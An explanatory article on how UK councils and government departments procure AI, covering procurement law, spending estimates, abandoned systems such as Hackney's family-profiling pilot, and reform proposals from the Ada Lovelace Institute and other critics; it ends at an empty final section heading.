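# The Ada Lovelace Institute and other critics of how UK public bodies buy AI

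## How UK public bodies buy AI, and why the government wants more of it

Procurement is how a public body defines a need, chooses a supplier, signs a contract and manages it. In the United Kingdom, councils, government departments and the National Health Service (NHS) get most of their artificial intelligence (AI) this way, because few build their own. Some of these systems write meeting minutes, while others score a family's risk of harm or the chance that a benefit claim is fraudulent. Ministers want public bodies to buy more AI and to buy it faster. Their critics, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, doubt that the buyers can judge what they are buying.

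### From a need to a contract

Suppose a council wants help checking housing benefit claims. Its officers first define the problem by asking which claims take too long, what data the council holds about them, and how anyone would know whether a new system had improved matters. They use the answers to write a specification, which sets out what the system must do. They can also talk to suppliers at this stage. The council has not yet committed to buying anything, so it will waste the least money if it discovers now that the data is poor or that the job does not need AI.

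The officers then choose how to buy, which depends first on the contract's value. The law normally requires a competition once that value reaches a threshold. The threshold is £207,720 for councils and £5,193,000 for defence and security works, according to *Public bodies hand out AI deals for £500m without competition* (2026), an article by Good Law Project, a campaign group that also brings legal cases. Below the threshold, a council follows its own standing rules, which often require a few quotes. Above it, the council can run its own competition or buy through a framework, a list of suppliers that a central body has already approved on agreed terms. It can also make a direct award, a contract given without a competition. Outside a framework, the law allows direct awards above the threshold only on listed grounds, such as when only one company can do the work or an emergency leaves no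 time for a competition.

The Crown Commercial Service used to be the central body. On 1 April 2026 the government merged it with several Cabinet Office teams to form the Government Commercial Agency, and existing frameworks and contracts stayed valid, according to the agency's page for buyers and suppliers, *Crown Commercial Service (CCS)*. About £33 billion of spending went through the old body's agreements in the year to March 2025, according to IT Channel Oxygen's *‘Greater value for the nation’* (2025). That is less than a tenth of the more than £400 billion the public sector spends on goods and services each year.

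For AI, the agency points buyers to a "dynamic purchasing system", which resembles a framework except that new suppliers can join while it runs. The Government Commercial Agency's *Artificial intelligence solutions* lists eight other agreements that cover AI, including G-Cloud 14, a catalogue of cloud services. Cinos' *Artificial Intelligence DPS*, a supplier's guide, describes how a council using the dynamic system registers, filters the suppliers into a shortlist and invites those on it to bid. Other frameworks let a buyer pick a supplier directly. In January 2026, the ministry responsible for local government gave the AI company Faculty a six-month contract worth £4.5 million to support its AI pilots. Contracts Finder (2026), an official register, classes this as a purchase from a framework. That category covers "a mini-competition or direct purchase", so the label alone does not show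 which took place.

Where there is a competition, officers score the bids against criteria announced in advance, such as price, quality and social value (the wider economic, social and environmental benefit of the purchase). The contract then settles who owns the data and whatever the supplier builds with it, what happens if the system performs badly, and how the council can leave. A weak exit clause makes vendor lock-in more likely, meaning that the buyer cannot leave a supplier without high cost. Councils that use a framework have limited freedom to change its standard terms. The Crown Commercial Service's *AI Buyers Guidance*, which predates the present law, told them to check that the framework permitted any change.

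The last stage, monitoring, is also the longest. Officers have to check that the system does what the supplier promised. With AI they have to check repeatedly, because the supplier may update the model and the population it is applied to will change.

Public bodies acquire some AI without going through this process, so they never write a specification for it. The Open Contracting Partnership, a non-profit that works on public purchasing, spoke to more than fifty practitioners and experts in the United States, Europe and elsewhere. It reported in *The surprising shifts in how the public sector is buying AI* that agencies also get AI through free pilots, grants, academic partnerships and new features in software they already own.

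### What the law asks of the buyer

The Procurement Act 2023, which took effect on 24 February 2025, governs most public purchasing in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Scotland has its own rules. Under the Act, a buyer must consider value for money, public benefit, openness and integrity. It must treat suppliers the same unless a real difference between them justifies different treatment, and it must publish notices throughout the purchase, including one before most direct awards. For most contracts above £5 million, it must also set and publish at least three performance indicators. Purchases that began under the old regulations stay under them, so the two regimes will overlap for years. The AI purchasing system opened in August 2022 and runs to 23 February 2029, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dynamic Purchasing System* entry.

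The Public Sector Equality Duty applies to nearly everything a public body in Great Britain does, including buying software, and the body cannot pass the duty to a supplier. The body must have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between people who share a protected characteristic, such as race, sex or disability, and people who do not.

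UK data protection law applies whenever a system handles personal data. A council needs a lawful basis for using the data and, with some exceptions, must tell people how it uses their data. It also needs a written contract with any supplier that processes the data on its behalf. If the use is likely to put people at high risk, the council must first carry out an impact assessment, which is a structured study of how the system may affect them.

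Under the Public Services (Social Value) Act 2012, public bodies in England, and some in Wales, must consider how buying a service might improve the economic, social and environmental well-being of their area before they start the purchase. The Act only requires them to consider this, so a council that thinks about social value and then chooses on price has complied. The equality duty similarly governs how a body reaches a decision, so a body can meet it and still buy a system that works badly.

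### The government's case

Much of the argument for AI starts from tight budgets. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Buying AI* (2024) reports that some council budgets have halved since 2010, and that almost one in five councils in a Local Government Association survey thought it fairly or very likely that they would soon have to declare effective bankruptcy. Meanwhile, demand for social care and help with homelessness has risen.

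Ministers' best-known figure is £45 billion a year in savings and productivity gains. It comes from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and describes what full digitisation of public services could achieve, according to *Progress pathways*, a guide by the IT supplier Version 1. AI is only part of that, and the figure is not a target. Departments' targets for AI, where they exist, are much smaller. Compare the Cloud's *Every UK Government Department Now Uses AI* gives the Treasury's benchmark as a net saving of about 1.5% from AI and automation by 2028-29.

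The programme dates from January 2025, when the government adopted a plan of 50 actions. A year later, the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) update reported that ministers had met 38 of them. AI now assists with a third of NHS chest X-rays, or 2.4 million scans. A thousand officials in 22 local authorities were using Minute, which writes up meetings. The government expected that by spring 2026 it would offer every council Extract, which turns old planning documents into usable data. It had also put out a tender for a tool to help planners decide applications, initially aiming to halve the time that the simplest ones take.

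Ministers called the state's purchasing power "a huge lever" and said they wanted to be a great customer, especially to start-ups. They had created AI Accelerator Tenders, meant to get products built at regional scale within six months, and a single point of entry for suppliers. Their new commercial strategy for AI gives priority to buying from the market. This seems slightly at odds with the government's decision to develop Extract, one of its main offers to councils, itself.

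By June 2026 the tone was more sober. The Government Digital Service (GDS) had spent ten months supporting the AI Exemplars, a set of pilots across departments, and it published its lessons in *What we learned from the Prime Minister’s AI Exemplars programme* (2026). GDS reported successes, such as AI tools that had summarised more than 150,000 meetings in the probation service, but moving from a pilot to wide use had proved "slow and resource intensive". Teams struggled to show value early on, their data was not ready, and they ran into "commercial and procurement constraints". Departments were also duplicating each other's work. GDS concluded that central government should back fewer, larger projects and remove shared barriers once for everyone. The difficulty of showing value early is perhaps the most important finding, because a team that cannot show a tool's value in a pilot has little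 to go on when it decides whether to buy at scale.

The newest programme aims to help small AI firms win public contracts. On 31 August 2026 the government opened the first four competitions under a £100 million Sovereign AI R&D Procurement Scheme. In *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026), HM Treasury argues that small firms with good ideas lose public contracts because they lack the turnover, cash reserves or track record of larger rivals. The scheme therefore pays companies up front where appropriate, lets them keep the intellectual property they create, and makes the state an early customer for unproven technology. The competitions cover NHS productivity, efficient computing, defence and the security of AI agents, and none has a local authority as its partner.

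By 2 December the scheme had grown to £180 million and had its first two winners, named in the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026). Arondite won £3.1 million for a system that lets the armed forces swap AI models from different suppliers without replacing the underlying system, a direct attempt to avoid lock-in. Doubleword won £2 million to make running AI models cheaper.

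### How much the public sector buys

The government publishes no total value for AI contracts. In answer to a parliamentary question in March 2026 about their value since July 2024, the minister, Ian Murray, named two online registers where individual contracts appear but gave no sum (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026).

The usual figures come from Tussell, a company that sells data on public contracts. The Open Contracting Partnership's figure of £573 million for 2025, as of that August, matches Tussell's count to mid-July, reported in Computing's *UK government has awarded £573m in AI contracts this year* (2025). *UK Public Sector AI Procurement Tracker* (Piggott, 2026) has since put the whole of 2025 at £1.18 billion and 2026 up to October at £1.59 billion across 554 contracts, though a chart on the same page shows £1.54 billion. The total since 2018 is £5.2 billion.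 Just over a third of the contracts came through frameworks, compared with about a quarter in the public sector generally.

The £5.2 billion total is a loose measure of what public bodies have spent on AI as most people would understand it. Tussell finds contracts by searching for keywords and counts their value at award, though they may run for several years. One Met Office supercomputer accounts for about £1 billion. The construction group Hochtief is among the largest "AI suppliers" with £300 million, the same sum listed for Blackpool Council as a buyer, which suggests that the count includes at least one building project. The count can also miss AI that comes with ordinary software, because the contract notice may not mention it. Still, the growth since 2023 is too steep for the counting method to explain.

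### Two systems that councils dropped

Critics took up the subject well before the present boom, after a run of purchases went wrong. Hackney, a borough in east London, tried the Early Help Profiling System, which the software company Xantura had designed to find children at risk of abuse or neglect before a crisis. It combined records of school exclusions, domestic abuse, youth offending and earlier referrals, and alerted social workers to families who might need support. London Councils, the umbrella body whose innovation programme helped fund the work, had presented the system in its *Venture Spotlight* as the way to protect children whom nobody knows to be vulnerable.

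The pilot cost £361,400 over four years, according to Hackney Citizen's *Town Hall drops pilot programme profiling families without their knowledge* (2019). The council did not tell families that it was using their data, saying that this could prejudice the process. For a time it also refused to disclose which datasets the system used, because Xantura had asked for commercial confidentiality. The system identified seven children who would benefit from early help and whom the council had not known about. The alerts ran alongside normal work and did not prompt any action, so the pilot could not show whether acting on them would have helped. Hackney dropped the pilot in 2019, saying that the data was more limited than expected and varied in quality.

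Xantura's chief executive, Wajid Shafiq, disagreed about the cause. He told The Guardian for its October 2019 article *One in three councils using algorithms to make welfare decisions* that the company had never failed to build a reliable model and that the bigger problem was getting regular updates of councils' data. Either way, the problem was the data, which a buyer can examine while writing the specification.

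North Tyneside council used software from the credit-rating company TransUnion to sort claims for housing and council tax benefit by risk of fraud, so that staff could check the risky ones more closely. Most of the claims that the software rated high-risk were actually lower-risk, and the council wrongly delayed payments to an unknown number of people. The council's own review, quoted in The Guardian, found that TransUnion "provides no reason for a case meeting a high-risk category" and that in most cases staff could not work one out. TransUnion replied that the risk groups were ultimately for councils to decide, and that councils could monitor accuracy and adapt their criteria. The reply has some force because the council held back the money, but it is hard for staff to correct the criteria without knowing why claims met them.

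*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) lists 61 automated systems that public bodies in the UK and comparable countries had paused or cancelled, ten of them in the UK. Thirty-one were already in use when they were stopped, which shows that buyers often discovered problems late. Doubts inside government about whether the system worked contributed to 31 of the decisions, more than any other factor. The count does not measure how often bought systems fail, because the researchers searched only for cancellations. They finished collecting cases in 2020, before generative AI reached public offices.

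The Ada Lovelace Institute came to study procurement through cases like these. The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust that funds social research, set up the institute in 2018 and remains its main funder. The institute's remit is to make data and AI work for people and society. It does research, engages the public and advises on policy, but has no regulatory powers. In studies of AI in the NHS, education and local government, its researchers kept returning to procurement, the stage at which a public body can still question a supplier and walk away. In 2024 the institute published two papers on how councils in England buy AI.

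## The Ada Lovelace Institute's findings on guidance and its proposed reforms

For the first of the two papers, *Buying AI*, the Ada Lovelace Institute's researchers read the documents a council officer would consult when buying AI and concluded that these do not explain how to buy it in the public interest. For the second, *Spending wisely*, they talked to people who buy, sell and regulate these systems.

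### Sixteen documents and more than fifty terms

The researchers chose 16 documents with help from people in central and local government. These ranged from statutes, such as the Social Value Act, to practical guides, such as the Office for AI's *Guidelines for AI procurement* (2020). The researchers listed every term that described a benefit to society or a way of securing one. They found more than 50 and sorted them into five themes: inequality and fairness, transparency, public engagement, public benefit or social value, and impact assessment. Fourteen terms related to fairness and eight to transparency.

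Definitions of AI varied too. One guide defines it as technology for tasks "commonly thought to require intelligence", while the 2023 white paper on AI regulation defines it by two traits, adaptivity and autonomy. A fixed scoring formula for benefit claims might count as AI under the first definition but not the second, and an officer who decided it was not AI might never read the AI guidance.

Some of the fourteen fairness terms may name different things, so their number alone does not prove that anyone is confused. The more serious criticism is that the documents conflict with each other. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's press release for the paper, *Local government needs better support for responsible procurement of AI* (2024), associate director Imogen Parker called the guidance "unclear, overlapping and sometimes conflicting".

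Fairness is the clearest case of a term with several meanings. Under the Public Sector Equality Duty, a council has to consider how a tool affects different groups, for example whether it makes more mistakes about disabled people than about others. Under data protection law, fairness depends on whether people would reasonably expect an organisation to use their data in that way, and whether the use harms them without justification. A supplier who promises a "fair" algorithm may mean something else, such as equal error rates in a statistical test.

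A council that wants to check whether a tool treats ethnic groups equally needs to know people's ethnicity. Data protection law treats that information as especially sensitive, and it also requires the council to use no more personal data than necessary. A cautious officer might therefore leave ethnicity out, and the council could then no longer test the tool for racial bias. Parker later wrote that Ada Lovelace Institute researchers had heard of patchy race and ethnicity data "simply being excluded", though gaps in the records may have been as much the reason as caution.

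The two laws can be reconciled, because data protection law allows organisations to use ethnicity data for equality monitoring under certain conditions. But an officer has to work this out from documents published by different regulators.

Many councils score social value using a list of standard measures, which are explained in a toolkit from the Local Government Association (LGA), which represents English councils. Some of the measures reward suppliers for donating to community projects, giving talks in schools or offering work placements to long-term unemployed people. A company could earn social value marks for a donation while selling a tool that harms the same community. The institute argued that social value should include the effects of the technology itself. Councils can already score those effects under quality, so the change would matter most where officers assume that the social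 value score covers them.

### What buyers and suppliers told the institute

Machirori and Studman (2024), in *Spending wisely*, interviewed 29 experts from 19 organisations and held a workshop with 17 participants. The experts came from councils, central government, regulators, suppliers, universities and charities. The researchers grouped what they heard into five problems:

1. Guidance is scattered and legislation is narrow, so buyers struggle to turn either into decisions.
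2. Councils often have poor data and old systems, which make AI less reliable and more expensive to install.
3. Buyers are unsure how AI tools work and cannot easily find out what other councils use.
4. Suppliers know much more about the products than councils do, so councils rely on what suppliers tell them.
5. A few large suppliers dominate the market, which limits choice and encourages vendor lock-in.

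These problems make one another worse. Some participants said vendors exaggerated how widely councils used their products and how well they worked, which is easier to do when councils do not share their experiences with each other. Data governance staff complained that colleagues brought them in after the decision to buy. Council staff did not know how to get redress if a tool did not work as promised.

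The paper is good evidence that these problems occur, but it gives little indication of how common they are. Machirori and Studman call their work "a small piece of research", and they often write that "some stakeholders" held a view without saying how many. They thank 19 participants by name, though the list is not complete. Four of the 19 worked for councils, in Barnsley, Camden and Manchester, and England has more than 300 councils. The researchers also did not follow any purchase from start to finish.

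The work also came before the Procurement Act 2023 took effect. That probably matters less than the small sample, because the Act has no special rules for AI and its requirement for performance indicators would not apply to a purchase as small as Hackney's pilot.

### AI that arrives without a purchase

*Buying AI* also describes "slipstreaming", in which AI arrives inside software that a public body already has. A council that uses Microsoft's office software, for instance, may find that it now includes Copilot, an AI assistant. The council has not started a new purchase, so nobody compares suppliers or asks for evidence that the assistant works. Equality and data protection law still apply, but the council skips the stage at which someone would normally check compliance.

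The institute suggested that councils audit which AI functions their staff use. *Spending wisely* then excluded upgrades from its scope, although its diagram of the buying process includes slipstreaming. This omission is awkward because the institute's reforms rely on procurement as the point where a council can ask questions. If much of councils' new AI arrives through updates, or through the free pilots that the Open Contracting Partnership described, better procurement won't cover it.

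### Buying a tool that flags families

For example, suppose that in 2024 a council wanted to buy a tool like Hackney's, which flagged families who might need early help.

The officers would begin by defining the problem. The Office for AI's guidelines told them to set a public benefit goal, but did not define public benefit. The council might want fewer children to enter care, more families to accept support, or lower spending, and a tool that is good for one goal may be poor for another. The Social Value Act required officers to consider consulting people, but guidance on the Act said consultation may be less relevant for "back office" services, without defining them. Only social workers would see this tool's alerts, so it looks like a back-office system, yet it could determine which families the council contacts.

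Data protection law would then require an impact assessment, because the tool profiles families using sensitive records. Councils commonly carry out a second to show that they have considered equality, and the Office for AI's guidelines recommended a third, on AI, which officers should start early and revisit. The guidance did not make clear which to use or which took priority. If the equality assessment needed ethnicity data but the data protection assessment advised against collecting it, officers would have to decide for themselves what to do.

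The Equality and Human Rights Commission's *Buying better outcomes* advised councils to write equality goals into the tender specification, such as a yearly increase in the use of a service by groups that had used it too little. That goal makes sense for a clinic, but if a tool flags families, more alerts about Black families could mean that more of them get help or that the council is watching them more closely. The guide covers public services in general and does not address this.

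Officers drafting the contract could follow the Office for AI's advice to require access to training data and information about how the model works, though suppliers often refuse.

The equality duty continues once the tool is in use. However, *Buying better outcomes* accepts that it may not be worthwhile for a supplier to monitor a contract that is low in value or involves little contact with the public. It suggests that the buyer could instead consult service users or review complaints. Neither would have worked well in Hackney, because families had never heard of the system and so could not complain about it.

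Better guidance could resolve some of these issues, such as the order of the assessments, but a council must judge for itself how many families it is acceptable to flag wrongly in order to find one child at risk. The institute's call for clarity sometimes makes it sound as if clearer wording could settle that question.

### The proposed reforms

*Buying AI* called on the government to consolidate its guidance, agree on definitions and separate legal duties from good practice. It also backed wider use of the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a form in which public bodies publish which algorithmic tools they use and how they use them.

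Its most specific proposal was for the Crown Commercial Service to design and pilot an algorithmic impact assessment standard for councils. Councils would use it early in a system's design and development to find risks and raise them with the supplier. The standard would also combine existing advice on assessing AI. The paper does not specify the assessment questions or the design of the pilot. It also warns that too many assessment frameworks could overload councils, so a new standard would help only if it replaced or combined some existing ones.

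*Spending wisely* went further and proposed a National Taskforce for Procurement of AI in Local Government. Central and local government would own it jointly, and it would run for at least three years. Its members would include government departments, regulators, the LGA and people with experience of buying AI. It would have four tasks:

1. Get regulators and legislators to make their documents clear, consistent and practical, and press for a route to redress when AI causes harm.
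2. Gather evidence on what AI councils use and what effects it has, and set measures of success.
3. Write contract templates and assessment frameworks that strengthen councils' bargaining position.
4. Design training that helps staff question suppliers' claims, and set up a panel of independent advisers.

Machirori and Studman first drafted separate recommendations for particular government bodies, but changed their minds after discussing the drafts with people in central and local government. Many groups were already working on parts of the problem, but they had too little money, duplicated one another's work and struggled to share information in time. Reports from frontline staff and residents did not always reach central government. The researchers concluded that more separate instructions would not overcome these divisions.

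The drawback of proposing a joint taskforce is that several departments must agree before it can start, whereas a single department can be held responsible for ignoring a recommendation addressed to it. The paper sets no budget for the taskforce and gives it no power to compel suppliers. The taskforce's first job would have been to find out how large the problem was, which the institute could not establish from its own research.

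### What has happened since

The LGA was "broadly supportive" of *Buying AI*, according to the news site Local Government Lawyer. Jenny McEneaney, one of the paper's reviewers, is listed in *Spending wisely* as working for the LGA, so this was not entirely an outside view.

There is no sign that the government has set up the taskforce. Machirori's *Time to reform the procurement of AI in local government* renewed the call in 2025, with more emphasis on dominant suppliers and on advice for poorer councils. The Local Government Association's *DSIT Consultation* response instead proposed a Local Government Centre for Digital Technology, which would support councils' purchases and help them bargain collectively. The centre would give councils more leverage than a taskforce that only issued templates.

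The government published more guidance in February 2025. In its AI Playbook, it told public bodies to involve their commercial staff from the start of an AI project. The Cabinet Office also reissued a procurement policy note on AI, but this was written mainly for central government and mostly covered suppliers' use of AI to write bids. Neither document gave councils the single account of how to buy AI that the institute had asked for.

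The Local Government Association (LGA) came closer with a guide for councils in England. It published the guide on 16 April 2025 with the equality and data protection regulators and the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI), according to Local Government Lawyer's *LGA publishes guide to procuring AI*. The LGA's *Responsibly buying AI* cites *Spending wisely* as evidence that staff need help to question suppliers. However, it is hard to credit the institute with the guide itself, because LOTI's *New guide to procurement, implementation and ongoing use of AI-based technologies* describes a year of joint work, which probably began before either paper appeared.

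The guide fills several of the gaps in the family-flagging example. It suggests merging the equality and data protection assessments and voluntarily adding an algorithmic impact assessment. It tells councils to put more effort into assessing tools that identify vulnerable people than into assessing tools that manage traffic, and to ask whether they could solve the problem without AI. It also covers upgrades and new features, which *Spending wisely* left out.

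Most of the guide consists of questions, so its value depends on whether staff can judge the answers. In its fictional example, a council interviews four chatbot suppliers. Two cannot answer questions about the equality duty or the diversity of their training data, and one cannot promise to keep data in the UK, so the council chooses the fourth. Real suppliers may well prepare better answers.

Councils were still having trouble a year later. In April 2026 the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG) held sessions on AI ethics with 60 councils, nearly a fifth of those in England. MHCLG's *From engagement to delivery* (2026) reports that councils found the guidance fragmented, hard to navigate and too general for daily decisions, and that they lacked clear minimum standards and the skills to buy AI. Attendance was voluntary, so councils with problems may have been more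 likely to come. The report is still the best support for the institute's findings, because it covers many more councils and comes from a ministry with little reason to exaggerate the failings of official guidance.

The ministry is now funding some of the work that the institute wanted a taskforce to do. It is paying the LGA to write an AI playbook for councils, expand a network where councils share experience, and produce a template that combines data protection, equality and other assessments. The template is the nearest thing so far to the institute's impact assessment standard. The Crown Commercial Service does not appear to have piloted such a standard before it became part of the Government Commercial Agency.

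This work belongs to Local AI, a new team described in MHCLG's *Introducing Local AI* (2026). The team helps councils navigate the AI market and builds tools for them to share, working with partners such as GDS Local, the Government Digital Service's unit for councils. Local AI exists to "accelerate and enable" responsible use, whereas the proposed taskforce would also have identified uses of AI that councils should avoid.

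In June 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, also promised guidance on the checks that public bodies should make when they buy off-the-shelf, cloud-based AI (Lepper, 2026, *Information watchdog to publish guidance for councils on procuring AI*). This could help with common office tools, provided that councils also apply the guidance when an update adds AI to them.

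Progress on the transparency standard has been mostly in central government. Departments must publish records, but the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* only encourages councils to do so. By April 2026 public bodies had published 125 records, according to *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. The government had also met its target of publishing a record by the end of 2025 for every relevant tool that departments had identified by March 2025. The target excluded the public bodies attached to departments and any tools that departments had failed to identify.

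Councils have published far less. Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) counted 26 recent records from central government and its agencies, and ten from devolved and local government together. Computer Weekly's *Transparency on public sector AI use fosters trust* reported that Sutton, in south London, was among the few councils to volunteer. A council considering a tool to flag families therefore still has little chance of finding a public record from another council that has tried one.

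## The case for an outside regulator and for open competition

Under the Ada Lovelace Institute's reforms, councils would still judge the AI they buy, but with more help. Albert Sanchez-Graells, a professor of economic law at the University of Bristol, thinks an outside authority should judge it instead, however good the guidance for public bodies is. Open Rights Group, which campaigns on privacy and free speech online, also wants an outside authority. Good Law Project objects instead that public bodies often buy AI without making suppliers compete.

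### Why better buying may not be enough

Sanchez-Graells was responding to the government's March 2023 white paper on AI regulation. Ministers had decided against a new law or regulator, and asked existing regulators to apply five principles, including transparency and fairness. No regulator had a remit that clearly covered the public sector, so much depended on public bodies themselves, which the government expected to "confidently and responsibly procure AI technologies". Sanchez-Graells calls this regulation by contract, because each buyer has to write protections for the public into its own contracts.

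In *AI regulation by contract*, a submission to Parliament, Sanchez-Graells says that regulating AI through contracts can work only if the obligations are clear, someone can enforce them, and public bodies have staff who can set and monitor them. He doubts that public bodies meet these conditions.

His argument starts with the civil service's many unfilled data jobs, which left its buyers negotiating with companies that knew far more about the products. Public bodies often hire consultants to fill the gap, but his 2023 University of Bristol briefing, *Guaranteeing public sector adoption of trustworthy AI*, warns that relying on them too heavily adds to the risk. A body that relies on consultants is less able to question a supplier itself. The consultants may also work for firms that sell AI. KPMG is the third-largest supplier in Piggott's count of public AI contracts, with £320 million since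 2018, and EY has £146 million.

Even if the government solved the skills problem, a benefits department that buys a tool to clear a backlog would still have to protect claimants whose cases the tool might get wrong, and those two aims can conflict. Sanchez-Graells (2024), in *Public Procurement, Digitalisation, and the Values Challenges*, uses accuracy as an example. No single figure, such as 90%, suits every use, so the buyer must choose one, then decide over what period to measure accuracy and how many errors in a row to tolerate. Most of these decisions come after the contract is signed, when the unit using the tool usually enforces the terms. If the backlog is growing, that unit has a reason to accept lower accuracy.

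Industrial policy adds to the conflict, because a buyer told to support British AI companies has another reason to be lenient with them. Sanchez-Graells had this worry about a £100 million taskforce in 2023, and it also applies to the newer Sovereign AI R&D Procurement Scheme.

The conflict of interest is the strongest part of his case, because training cannot remove it. Hospitals buy medicines, but an independent regulator first decides whether companies may sell them.

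He also thinks procurement law gives buyers poor tools. The law limits how precisely a buyer can prescribe a technology and requires the buyer to consider equivalent products, but there is no accepted way to compare products on qualities such as explainability. Buyers will probably fall back on industry standards, which lets suppliers influence the rules they have to meet.

### The authority he proposed

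In 2023 Sanchez-Graells proposed an independent AI in the Public Sector Authority with two main powers. It would approve industry standards before public bodies could use them in tenders, and write its own where none was good enough. Public bodies would also need a licence from it before they deployed an AI system. To get one, a body would have to publish information about the system and show that it had a sound reason to use AI, clear lines of responsibility and enough resources.

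The licence would cover AI that a public body built as well as AI it bought. In principle, it could also cover features added through software updates, which procurement misses. The authority would then have to decide which updates were big enough to need a new licence, and that could be a lot of work.

Sanchez-Graells's *Responsibly Buying Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls the government's approach a "regulatory hallucination", meaning a confident, plausible but wrong answer. In *UN WG on business and human rights' report on AI procurement* (2025), he still wanted a dedicated authority, though he had conceded in 2024 that there was "no political will for it" and had started to look for a second-best way to slow things down.

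He called this alternative "friction". A public body would have to compare using the AI with doing the job without it, and ask whether it was choosing AI only because there was funding for it. It would assign a dedicated team with a mix of skills, and agree in advance on when it could stop the project. The Local Government Association's guide already asks councils whether they could manage without AI, so some of this is close to existing advice. The weakness is that the public body would again be checking itself.

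In early 2025 the National Audit Office, which audits central government, reported that government had too few people with digital commercial skills and awarded digital contracts without enough preparation. Sanchez-Graells concluded that buying AI faster was "a very bad idea", because mistakes would become harder and more expensive to undo each year.

### Sorting tasks by the harm an error could do

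Licensing every use of AI would treat meeting summaries the same way as child protection alerts. In *AI and the Public Sector*, a paper for Open Rights Group, Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2026) uses a matrix to distinguish such tasks by how much they vary from case to case and whether an error could interfere with someone's human rights.

| | An error could interfere with human rights | An error probably would not, and staff could usually reverse it |
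|---|---|---|
| **Varied, non-routine task** | Unsuitable for AI: errors may be frequent and hard to spot | Possibly suitable, mainly for testing a system, but inefficient |
| **Routine, standardised task** | Feasible but possibly unsuitable: staff may stop checking | Suitable |

Mackenzie-Gray Scott does not place any tasks in the matrix. Checking housing benefit claims for fraud, which North Tyneside used software to do, would probably go in the bottom left. The claims follow a standard form, but a wrongly delayed payment can leave a family unable to pay the rent. He worries that a system doing such tasks will usually be right, so staff will come to trust it and miss the rare mistake.

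The mistakes in North Tyneside were not rare. The matrix is based on the assumption that AI does routine work reliably, which a buyer would have to test. It is more useful for deciding which systems need the closest checks than for predicting which will work.

Mackenzie-Gray Scott also wants a public authority that is independent of government and industry and accountable to Parliament. It could block a system, enforce audits, oversee AI procurement, and require a new authorisation before a public body used a system for a different purpose. High-risk systems would need fresh approval after a set period. This goes further than a single licence because it would force public bodies to re-examine tools already in daily use.

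He also suggests, as a subject for public debate, a ban on any system whose engineers cannot explain why it made an error. If applied strictly, the ban would rule out most large language models, including some that his matrix would probably allow, such as those that write up meetings. It would need to be narrowed before it could become law.

### What the figures on uncontested deals show

On 10 November 2026 Good Law Project reported that public bodies had signed more than 280 AI contracts, worth over £500 million, without competition since Labour took office in July 2024. Another 42 had involved only limited competition.

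The figures come from Sell to State, a company that searches contract descriptions for terms such as AI, LLM and ChatGPT. They exclude long-term agreements with pre-approved suppliers. They also miss AI contracts whose descriptions contain none of the search terms, such as a £240 million deal between the Ministry of Defence and Palantir, a US data company. Good Law Project therefore calls its estimate conservative.

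The search also picks up contracts that are only partly about AI. The largest is a deal for KPMG and EY to run a "National School" for civil servants, which will teach leadership and management as well as digital skills and AI. Good Law Project does not give the deal's value, so its share of the £500 million is unclear.

The headline figure of 280 deals is less alarming than it seems. Good Law Project acknowledges that the law did not require a tender for 60% of the contracts in the data. The article does not make it entirely clear whether that percentage applies to the 280 deals, but if it does, about 170 of them needed no tender. Some of the buyers in those deals may have asked several firms for quotes anyway.

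Most of the £500 million probably went through contracts big enough that they would normally need a competition. If each of those 170 contracts had been worth £207,720, the threshold for councils, they would have totalled about £35 million, though the true sum could be larger because defence thresholds are higher. More than a third of the contracts were direct awards or had no published call for competition. One was a £12 million deal between the Ministry of Defence and Adarga, a start-up, for a military AI platform.

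Good Law Project does not say what share of all AI contracts this represents. Piggott's figures can be used for a rough comparison, although they come from another company with its own search terms. If half of the 2024 contracts came after the election, public bodies awarded about 1,240 AI contracts worth £3.1 billion between the election and October 2026. The uncontested deals would then be a little over a fifth of the contracts and about a sixth of the value. Public bodies would still have awarded most contracts through competition, or at least bought from a framework.

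### Frameworks, large suppliers and lock-in

Good Law Project's total excludes purchases made through frameworks, but these can also shut suppliers out. Some of the Ada Lovelace Institute's interviewees said that frameworks priced out small suppliers, and complained of long contracts and lock-in. A council that buys through a framework could therefore still have little real choice.

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) heard similar complaints from businesses across many sectors. The CMA's *Public procurement in the national interest* (2026) explains that preparing a bid costs about the same whatever the firm's size, so the burden is greater for small firms. Large companies also employ specialists who know the process, and tests of past performance favour firms that already have public contracts. One medical equipment supplier said that the NHS required a carbon reduction plan, a sustainability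 assessment, a modern slavery assessment and a cybersecurity certificate. Each requirement has a reasonable purpose, but together they can discourage small companies from bidding.

Competition is also limited further up the supply chain, in the cloud computing that much AI runs on. Microsoft and Amazon each have 30% to 40% of the UK market for cloud infrastructure, according to the CMA, and Google has 5% to 10%. A council might choose between several small AI companies that all depend on the same two providers.

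Lock-in builds up after the purchase, as a council moves its records into the supplier's system, connects the system to other software and trains staff to use it. If the supplier also keeps the model it adapted using the council's data, a rival would have to start again. Procurement law can reinforce this by allowing a direct award to the existing supplier for additional services if switching would cause incompatibility and disproportionate technical difficulties. A council that failed to plan its exit may therefore have a lawful reason not to hold a competition next time.

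Mackenzie-Gray Scott proposes that the state run an open-source platform, whose code anyone can inspect and adapt. Suppliers would have to build components compatible with it, so that a public body could replace one without replacing the whole system. The state would keep the data, the logs and the models. He also wants the public sector to develop open-source alternatives to commercial AI instead of paying recurring fees for systems it cannot examine.

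The government has begun to move this way in defence with its contract for Arondite's system. Replaceable parts would help councils sooner than publicly built AI would, because to build its own AI the state would have to recruit the engineers Sanchez-Graells says it lacks.

### Replies to the critics

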